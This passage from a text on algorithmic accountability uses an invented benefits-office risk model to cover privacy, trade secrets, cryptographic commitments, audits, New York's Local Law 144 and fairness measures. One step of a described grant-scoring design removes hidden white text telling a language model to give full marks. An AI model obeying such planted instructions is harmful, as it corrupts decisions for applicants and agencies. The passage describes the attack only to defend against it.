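Sending more information to more people also exposes claimants. The GDPR creates part of this tension between accountability and privacy. It requires organisations to follow its principles and be able to demonstrate that they do, which takes records. But those principles also require them to collect no more personal data than they need, use the data only for compatible purposes, and delete or anonymise them once the purpose is fulfilled.

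Testing for discrimination conflicts most clearly with privacy. To compare false flag rates, the office must know which claimants were born abroad and which claims were correct. Country of birth is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, but it can suggest ethnic origin, which is. An office that records neither has less sensitive data that could leak, but it cannot directly check whether its model treats the groups differently. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, provided that they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. In the invented case, this permission helps the vendor, which developed the model, more than the office, which holds the claimants' files.

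Even the results of a test can identify people. Suppose the office publishes its flag counts by country of birth, and only three claimants come from one country. If the model flagged all three, anyone who knows one of them can tell that the office suspected an error in her claim. The office could combine small groups before publishing and give the full figures only to an auditor.

Explanations can reveal other people's data, including data from the records that trained the model. This happens most directly when a flag is explained by showing the claimant a similar old claim. If she lives in a small town, three late forms and a large household may be enough for her to recognise a neighbour. An outsider can also query a model repeatedly and infer things about its training records from the answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites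 work in which Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from language models. The risk depends on the kind of explanation. From a letter saying that one fewer late form would have prevented the flag, the claimant learns about her own claim and a little about the model, but hardly anything about a particular neighbour.

Detailed logs create a risk even if the office never publishes them. A log that lets a court reconstruct a decision contains the claimant's income, her household and every address she has reported. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may interest the police or people running surveillance programmes, and that a leak would do most harm to people who are already vulnerable. The log that shows a forty-second review also records what the caseworker does all day. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encrypting the records, limiting who may open them, and logging everyone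 who does.

Deleting logs quickly would reduce these risks but could destroy the evidence for an appeal. If claimants have a year to appeal and the office keeps its logs for only six months, the minimum under the AI Act, the logs may be gone when a claimant appeals in the ninth month. The office could keep the score, the inputs and the caseworker's action until the appeal deadline has passed, and delete the rest earlier. The GDPR sets no single retention period, so the office has to justify the one it chooses.

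### Trade secrets and gaming

Trade secrecy also conflicts with disclosure, but it protects a firm's profits rather than anyone's private life. In Australia, according to Cobbe and colleagues, an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rent subsidies because the system belonged to a supplier and contained protected intellectual property. Idaho likewise called the formula behind its disability budgets a trade secret.

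When two people's privacy interests clash, leaving out names or small groups often helps. A public office can deal with a vendor more simply, by making disclosure a condition of the contract. Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommend terms that let the buyer audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. Vendors that dislike the terms can choose not to bid, a choice that claimants who need an income don't have. In the EU, since case C-203/22, a firm must also show information it claims is secret to the authority or court that decides how much of it the affected person may see.

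Officials also have reason to keep the rule secret because people might game it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that looks for certain signs of evasion. If it published the signs, evaders would avoid them and continue to evade. The argument is strongest when people can easily change a sign without changing what it indicates. Claimants who knew that late forms added points could submit theirs on time and still misstate their income. The argument is much weaker for the 15 points added for moving, since few people would stay in an unsuitable flat to lower a risk score.

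### Sealed commitments

Even if the office posted its formula online, a claimant could still wonder whether the office had used it in her case. The logs do not fully settle the question, because whoever controls a computer can often rewrite them. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose that organisations prove how they reached a decision, even when the rule and the data have to stay secret.

Their first tool is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. One common way to make one is to compute

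*c* = H(*k*, *m*)

where *m* is the document, *k* is a long random number that serves as the opening key, and H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The office publishes *c*. Nobody can work out the document from it, and the office cannot find a different document that produces the same string. If a court later demands the document, the office hands over *m* and *k*, and the court repeats the calculation to see whether it gets *c*.

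The random key matters because some secrets are easy to guess. A risk score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values. If the office published the hash of the score alone, anyone could compute all 101 hashes and see which one matched.

A commitment holds the office to one document but doesn't show that the document contains anything sensible. The office could commit to a blank page, and nobody else would know until a court asked to see it.

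### Proof without disclosure

The second tool, the zero-knowledge proof, fills this gap. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind examiner holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks a second person, the prover, whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the examiner can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red. To prove a software calculation, the prover turns its steps into equations, and a few random checks are almost certain to expose a false step.

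In the benefits office, the two tools would work together as follows:

1. Before the year begins, the office publishes commitment *A* to its scoring formula and threshold.
2. For each claim, it publishes commitment *B* to the claimant's data and commitment *C* to the result.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the result in *C*.
4. The claimant receives the keys to *B* and *C*. She checks that the office used her correct data and that *A* is the same commitment as for everyone else.
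5. If she appeals, a court can order the office to open *A* and can compare the rule with the published commitment.

The public would learn that the office had applied the same rule to everyone and had committed to that rule before seeing this year's claims. The public would not learn the rule itself or anyone's income. The office could also prove some properties of the rule, such as that changing only a claimant's gender would not change her score.

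Kroll and his co-authors apply the method to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing favourites, and winners may face reprisals at home as presumed collaborators. The lottery for the fiscal year 2012 initially reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing the code would not remove the suspicion, because the program gets its random numbers from the computer's operating system and a second run would produce different winners. Applicants also don't want the government to publish their names.

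Under the proposal, the State Department would commit to the program and the applications, then compute every random choice from one starting number, called a seed. Part of the seed would come from a public draw or outside organisations, so that officials could not rerun the lottery until they liked the result. Officials could still add invented applicants and give a winning place to someone else, and the authors concede that this is technically difficult to rule out.

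Other researchers have applied similar methods to government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to records of court-ordered surveillance and prove that they followed the procedure, without alerting the person under investigation. The researchers report that the cryptography runs efficiently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules themselves are secret, using a method that prevents officials from back-dating a record.

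Organisations are limited in what they can prove about machine learning by the computation such proofs require. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a zero-knowledge proof of how a developer trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and identifies the computation required as the obstacle to doing the same for larger models. The two-line benefits formula would be much easier to prove than the output of a large language model, for which Bicakci considers the computation still prohibitive. This gives a city another reason to prefer a simple model.

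### A cheaper record for language models

Bicakci's April 2026 proposal is for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. An agency wants to keep the scoring criteria secret so that applicants don't tailor their writing to the model, but a rejected applicant may doubt that the agency used the approved model on her unaltered text. The design replaces mathematical proof with evidence from a processor that keeps part of its memory closed even to the people who run the computer.

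1. The agency computes a hash of the applicant's file. It then removes hidden text, such as white letters on a white page that instruct the model to give full marks, records what it removed, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. The processor loads the model, the scoring criteria and the instructions, hashes them, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. An independent verifier compares this result with a public list of approved hashes.
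4. The model assesses the text inside the closed memory. The system signs the scores and written reasons together with the hashes and a trusted time stamp.
5. The agency stores the signed record in a log that it cannot alter without leaving a trace.

A human panel sees the model's assessment and makes the final decision. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can confirm which model and criteria the agency used and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

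The design has no prototype or measurements, so its cost in a working agency is unknown. It also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which a zero-knowledge proof does not. Somebody has to maintain the list of approved hashes, and an agency that kept its own list could approve whatever it liked. Bicakci would prefer that an independent body maintain it. The signature shows only that the model produced the written reasons, and those reasons may leave out factors that influenced the score.

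### What no proof can settle

A proof starts from the data that the office entered. If a clerk recorded one of the claimant's three forms as late when it had arrived on time, the office can still prove that the formula gives 75, although her correct score is 65. The claimant has to notice the mistake herself, so she needs the key to her own data. A proof about the formula also cannot show whether the caseworker read the file before stopping the payment.

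Above all, a proof that the office followed its rule does not show that the rule is just. Kroll and colleagues point out that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy. The office could commit in January to a formula that adds 20 points for everyone born abroad, then publish a valid proof for each of the year's 10,000 claims. The public might not learn about the 20 points until a court or an auditor made the office open the commitment, unless somebody had demanded proof that country of birth played no part.

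## Audits of algorithms

An auditor could notice the effect of those 20 points without opening the commitment, by comparing how often the model flags people born abroad with how often it flags everyone else. An audit systematically checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated standard. The standard might be a law, a limit on wrong flags in the vendor's contract, or a rule of thumb about how differently a system may treat two groups. Lawmakers who demand audits often leave the term vague, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) turns the standard into written criteria and requires the auditor to say whether the system meets them.

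Audits also differ in who carries them out. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff examine the system. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires an outside firm and usually agrees with it on what to examine. An independent auditor, such as a newspaper testing a website or a national audit office using its legal powers, needs neither the organisation's money nor its permission. Employees can see the most but may risk their jobs by reporting it. Journalists often have to work from outside the system, though they can publish what they find.

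Laws and companies sometimes use "independent" more loosely, to describe any auditor from another firm. By that usage, a consultancy would count as independent even if the head of the benefits office chose and paid it.

### From housing tests to fake accounts

Many outside audits follow a method developed to detect discrimination in areas such as housing. Two people with similar incomes and references but different ethnic origins ask the same landlord about a flat. One pair proves little, because the landlord may have let the flat between the two visits, so organisers send many pairs and compare how landlords treated them. As Kun recounts, such tests inspired Christian Sandvig and his co-authors to propose audits of online platforms in 2014. They described five designs:

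- **Code audit:** researchers read the program itself, which companies rarely allow.
- **Noninvasive user audit:** researchers ask ordinary users what they did and saw. Users may misremember, and the researchers cannot tell what caused any difference between them.
- **Scraping audit:** a program sends the platform many queries and stores the answers. This shows how results vary between queries, but not how the platform treats different people.
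- **Sock puppet audit:** software poses as users with chosen characteristics. This comes closest to the housing test, because the researchers control every difference between the accounts.
- **Crowdsourced audit:** many real people follow the same instructions and send in their results.

Scraping and fake accounts often break a website's terms of use, so US researchers feared prosecution under a federal computer crime law. Sandvig and others challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking such terms is not by itself a crime under that law.

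Submitting fake claims to a benefits office could be fraud, so an auditor would ask the office to run invented claims through a copy of the model. A paired test could use two claims that differ only in the claimant's country of birth. The two-line formula from earlier, which adds points for late forms and for moving house, would give both the same score because it doesn't use country of birth. But if people born abroad move more often, the 15 points for moving will still get them flagged more often. The paired test only shows whether country of birth itself changes the score, so the auditor would also have to check the office's records to see how often the model flags each group.

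### Audits inside the company

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a procedure for internal audits that takes place before launch, when a company can still change or abandon a product. It draws on practice in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. The vendor of the benefits model could follow its five stages like this:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors write down what the model is for, which principles it should meet and whom it could harm.
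2. **Mapping:** they find out who builds and uses the model, interview those people and list ways in which it could fail.
3. **Collecting documents:** they gather descriptions of the training data and the model. If nobody can say where the old claims came from, the auditors have already found a problem.
4. **Testing:** they run the model, including on claims designed to make it fail, and rate the risks.
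5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on repairs, or recommend against the launch.

A company's own auditors can question its engineers and stop a fault before it reaches any claimant, which outsiders can rarely do. But the company pays their salaries, its managers still decide whether to launch, and the public may never see the report. Raji and her colleagues illustrated the procedure with hypothetical products, so their paper doesn't show that companies using it release better systems.

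Internal checks matter a great deal in the EU because the AI Act lets developers of most high-risk systems, including benefits software, assess their own products. A vendor could therefore sell such software to a city without any outsider having tested it.

### Two tests that disagree

Suppose that in one year the benefits model flags 480 of 8,000 claims from people born in the country (6 percent) and 240 of 2,000 claims from people born abroad (12 percent).

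An auditor who can check only a sample has to consider chance. Auditors commonly accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and want at least an 80 percent chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. The number of claims needed from each group is then

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

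Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flag rates, *p̄* is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. With rates of 0.06 and 0.12, the top of the fraction is about 1.28 and the bottom is 0.0036, so the auditor needs about 356 claims from each group. The office takes a little over nine weeks to receive that many from people born abroad.

Smaller differences require far more data. To detect a gap between 6 and 9 percent, the auditor would need about 1,209 claims from each group. With 50 claims from each, she would have less than a 20 percent chance of detecting even the doubled rate, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the rates are equal. With a full year of claims, even a difference between 6 and 7.5 percent would be statistically significant, but that would not show whether it is large enough to matter.

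The four-fifths rule tests the size of a difference between groups. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring. They compare the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the benefits office, the favourable outcome is not being flagged. That is the outcome for 94 percent of people born in the country and 88 percent of people born abroad, a ratio of 0.94. The model passes comfortably, although it flags people born abroad twice as often as people born in the country.

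It could flag 24 percent of their claims, four times the rate for everyone else, and still pass. The rule is insensitive here because most people in both groups get the favourable outcome. The auditor could instead divide the flag rates, which gives 6/12, or 0.5. But a model that flagged one claim in a thousand from one group and two in a thousand from the other would also score 0.5, though few people would find it as worrying.

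| Test | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test on 356 claims from each group | Probably detects the gap | Whether the gap is large enough to matter |
| Four-fifths rule applied to escaping a flag | 0.94, a pass | That one group gets twice as many flags |
| Ratio of the flag rates | 0.5 | How rare flags are |

All three tests also depend on how the auditor defines the groups. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 people born abroad come from one country, and the model flags 40 percent of them but only 5 percent of the others. That makes 160 flags plus 80, or 12 percent overall, so an auditor who looks only at the overall rate would miss the much higher rate for people from that country. The tests also do not distinguish flags on wrong claims from flags on correct ones, and much of the dispute over fairness measures concerns this distinction.

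The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status in federal hiring law. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for its review. The commission's agenda listed January 2027 as the effective date, according to the law firm Ogletree. Auditors could still calculate the ratio used in the rule, and New York City requires it under its own rules.

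### Outputs, internals and documents

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what she may examine.

| Access to | What she can learn about the benefits model | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and flags | How often it flags each group, and whether changing one fact changes the score | Failures on unusual claims she didn't think to try |
| The model itself | Which facts count, and which combinations push a score to 70 | What caseworkers do with a flag |
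| Documents and staff | Who chose the threshold, what the vendor tested and how long reviews take | Whether the software works as the documents describe |

Auditors can learn a great deal about a system from its outputs, without seeing how it works. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software this way, using programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

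That method works when the auditor already suspects which groups to compare. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than access to a system's outputs. An auditor with access to a neural network's internals can have a computer search for the inputs most likely to make the network fail, instead of guessing at them. Documents can show what no test of the software can, such as that the vendor knew about a fault before the sale.

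More access is not always more useful. A city auditor without a technical team would learn more from a list of the cases a system flagged in a month than from a million numbers taken from a neural network. Companies object that wider access could let outsiders copy a model or leak personal data, though auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality.

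### When the system is adjusted to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when a car was being tested and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. The deception was discovered after researchers measured emissions on the road. A vendor could cheat an algorithm audit in a similar way if it knew which invented claims the auditor would submit.

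A system can also become adjusted to a test without any fraud. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the auditor will compare the flag rates of people born in the country and people born abroad. They try 50 versions of the model and keep the one with the smallest gap. That version may have reduced flags for the 1,600 people who already had few, but not for the 400 from one country. Its small gap may also be partly due to luck on the claims used for testing. The published gap would then be accurate for the test but would be weak evidence of how the system will treat next year's claimants.

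An auditor can guard against this by publishing the standard in advance but keeping the test cases secret. She can also use several measures and compare the test results with records of real decisions, which are harder to manipulate.

### Why an audit result can expire

Even an honest audit result describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined how long such a result stays accurate for language models that organisations rent from a provider. The models had to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Each comparison used the same business pitch but varied the founder's name and university to suggest a different gender, origin or level of prestige. The more prestigious universities included Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the less prestigious ones included Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

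Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. Founders from the prestigious universities received more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October, six models judged the original and five other pitches, and the preference held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini doesn't call the preference unfair, since a good degree might predict success, but used it because it was large enough to follow over time.

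The preference persisted, but its size and form changed:

- **The same model name:** OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave graduates of the prestigious universities 16,950 euros more on average in 2025 and 12,966 euros more a year later. A preference for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared.
- **A successor:** DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these graduates 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap shrank from 30,435 to 9,403 euros.

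DeepSeek's bias had mostly moved from the amounts paid to funded founders into the decision about whom to fund. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen by two thirds. Facchini also cites a study by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win, which an auditor who checked only the bottom of the ranking would have missed.

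The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is inconclusive. The differences between the two years were statistically significant as a group, but no individual difference was significant under the stricter of two tests. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed noticeably within five weeks, but each model was rerun only once, so the study cannot distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation.

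The evidence that models disappear is much firmer. Of the four models tested in 2025, two had been retired a year later, a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI and Mistral normally promise six months' notice for such models but gave three. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with that model's successor. Google announced this in a list of changes on its website but doesn't disclose it in the answers. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

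Facchini recommends that every answer record the model version, that changes to a model trigger a new audit, and that auditors test a provider's whole family of models. Testing the whole family would reveal lasting preferences, such as the one for famous universities, but would not tell a regulator the current size of a gap, which varied considerably from model to model. An office that runs the two-line formula on its own computers controls when the formula changes, though it would still need to repeat the audit if its mix of claimants changed.

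### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers to use certain software for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems.

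The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, as in the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement and may keep using the software, although the ratio may expose it to a discrimination suit. The audits do not cover age or disability, so they could not have tested the central claim in the Workday case, that Workday's software disadvantages older applicants.

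If software gives candidates a score, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this method cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. For example, an employer might have 100 male and 100 female candidates, with half of each group scoring 40. The other men all score 90 and the other women all score 55. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only candidates who score above 80, it will interview 50 men and no women.

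The rules also leave important choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision, or what access and evidence the auditor needs. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report problems with data reliability and with which groups the tests include. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that developed software to help employers comply, so they know the practical problems well but also have a commercial interest in audits.

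Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Lara Groves and colleagues separately counted 19 published audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city interprets this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that decides its recruiters give the score no more weight than a CV can conclude that it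 needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check. A missing report may therefore mean a violation, an exemption or no software at all, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the software is fair, or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can seek penalties of up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper summarises the findings:

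- The department had examined the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations.
- When the staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, operators misdirected 75 percent of the calls, which never reached the department.
- The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

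Complaints were a poor basis for enforcement because rejected applicants often don't know that an employer used such software. An agency would avoid this problem by looking for unpublished audits itself.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the political climate has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money, more staff and a new research division, and counts algorithmic decisions among his priorities. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, and the law firm advises companies to list the hiring software they use. But even with a larger budget for the department, employers will still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

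### Whether audits have consequences

The most encouraging evidence comes from Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit, which named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. All three companies released new versions of their software, and when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of these women. The comparison suggests that public naming helped, although the companies might have differed in other ways. The audit needed no legal power because bad publicity was enough of a consequence for firms that sold to many customers, whereas a benefits office has no customers who could go elsewhere.

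In 2024, Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted, partly depending on their design and the institutions around them. For example, an academic might measure a bias precisely but publish the result where no regulator reads it, while a campaign group might test fewer cases but present them at a council meeting attended by the people affected.

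The tools available to auditors have the same weakness. Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed 435 tools, sorting them by seven stages of an audit:

1. discovering that a system exists and what harm it may do
2. choosing principles and norms
3. gathering information that the organisation makes available
4. collecting data from outside
5. analysing performance
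6. communicating the results
7. pressing for change

Many tools help auditors set standards or evaluate a system. The researchers found far fewer that help auditors discover harms at the start of an audit, or communicate and act on the results at the end. A count of tools is only a rough guide, since one good tool for finding hidden systems could be more useful than many that calculate ratios. But the finding is consistent with New York's experience, where auditors could calculate impact ratios but the city struggled to find violations.

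Kun compares these seven stages with his own model of accountability and notices that they include neither a discussion with the audited organisation nor an update to the system. Both matter in the benefits office. If an auditor reports the doubled flag rate, the manager may have a good explanation, or may lower the points for moving. He can also ignore the report, unless the contract or the council obliges him to respond.

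### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to get yearly environmental audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They assigned auditors to a random half, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid accurate auditors more.

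Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just below the legal limit when their real emissions were higher. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and their factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution auditors also have a legal limit and an instrument for measuring emissions, whereas algorithm auditors often have to choose both the standard and the test, which makes it easier for an auditor who wants to please a client to do so.

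New York's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or use the software, or who have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Groves and her colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that it did not define independence clearly enough.

A paid audit can still be useful if the client cannot suppress the result. Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with computer games, funded an audit of its code by researchers at Northeastern University. They published their finding that the software applied the four-fifths rule as promised. But the audit did not set out to test whether success at the games predicts success at work, which may matter more to a rejected applicant. Readers of a commissioned audit should therefore consider which questions the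 contract allowed as well as what the audit found.

Public audit offices face less of this pressure, because the bodies they examine cannot dismiss them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. A city could similarly let its own auditor choose who tests the benefits model, and pay the tester from the council's budget instead of the benefits office's.

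## Accountability and fairness

The council needs a standard to judge the doubled flag rate for people born abroad, and fairness between groups is an obvious candidate. But researchers measure fairness in many ways, and most of these measures conflict when the groups differ. A forum can therefore use fairness as a standard only after someone has chosen a measure and defended the choice.

### One model, two true descriptions

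Suppose the office checks every claim at the end of the year and compares the results with the model's flags.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Flags | 480 | 240 |
| Flags on wrong claims | 240 | 120 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 50% | 50% |
| Catch rate (share of wrong claims flagged) | 60% | 60% |
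| False flag rate (share of correct claims flagged) | 240 of 7,600, or 3.2% | 120 of 1,800, or 6.7% |

The vendor can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable for everyone and that the model catches the same share of errors in both groups. Yet among people whose claims were correct, those born abroad were twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the other group.

Chouldechova (2017) used a counting argument in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show why better engineering cannot simply remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of wrong claims among *N* claims.

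1. The model catches *pN* × catch rate wrong claims.
2. For every right flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. At 50 percent precision, that is one wrong flag for each right one.
3. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* correct claims gives the false flag rate.

*N* cancels out, which leaves

false flag rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × catch rate

The false flag rate is 0.05/0.95 × 1 × 0.6, or 3.2 percent, for people born in the country and 0.10/0.90 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7 percent, for people born abroad. The rates differ only because *p*, the share of wrong claims, differs. If precision and catch rates are equal across the groups, the false flag rates can match only when both groups have the same share of wrong claims, or when the model makes no wrong flags or catches no wrong claims.

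The office can still decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova lists three options, which would work out like this:

- **Unequal false flag rates:** the office leaves the model as it is.
- **Unequal catch rates:** the office lowers the false flag rate for people born abroad to 3.2 percent and keeps precision at 50 percent. The model then catches only about 57 of their 200 wrong claims, instead of 120.
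- **Unequal precision:** the model still catches 120 of those claims but wrongly flags only 57 correct ones, so 68 percent of its flags on people born abroad are right. This requires better information about their claims.

Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be preferable in some cases. A bad way for the office to achieve it would be to wrongly flag about 267 more people born in the country. This would raise their false flag rate to 6.7 percent, equalising the rates without helping anyone.

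### The COMPAS dispute

The same conflict lay behind the 2016 argument over COMPAS, a score that predicts the risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

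Northpointe, the score's maker, defended it by a different measure in *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that higher scores were equally predictive for both races. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this. Among defendants with higher scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

Both sides cited true figures. In these data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so with roughly equal precision, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups. Chouldechova calculated that to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level at equal precision, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28 percent it missed.

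But the identity explains only part of the gap. If COMPAS had been as precise for Black defendants as for white ones, and had flagged the same share of reoffenders, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 38 percent. It was 45 percent mainly because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with 52 percent of white reoffenders.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that ProPublica also made a data-processing error, which inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The error affects precision, the measure Northpointe relied on, but hardly changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

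Both sides rely on arrest data, although the question was who would commit another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, every figure in the dispute may be misleading. The benefits office has the same problem if its caseworkers used to search the files of people born abroad more thoroughly, because the 10 percent figure would then partly reflect how thoroughly they searched.

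### Why someone must justify the measure

Each fairness measure protects some people and disadvantages others, and mathematics alone does not determine which one to use. Whoever chooses a measure is therefore making a decision that affects people and owes them an explanation. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that impact assessments should explain why a measure suits the particular use. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) recommends that policymakers tell affected groups which notion of fairness they chose and what they gave up for it, because just calling a system fair can hide these compromises.

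The law rarely specifies which measure of fairness to use. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to look for bias without specifying a measure, and that New York City's comparison of selection rates can miss other kinds of discrimination. It recommends that vendors disclose their measure when they sign a contract. Otherwise, a city might combine two products designed around incompatible kinds of fairness.

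One objection is that a suitable standard already exists. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, criticised ProPublica for ignoring the established standards of educational and psychological testing, under which a score is judged by whether it predicts equally well for each group. COMPAS did well by that test. Among defendants it rated high-risk, 73 percent of white and 75 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. Flores and his colleagues attributed the groups' different rearrest rates to defendants' behaviour and the justice system, not to the score.

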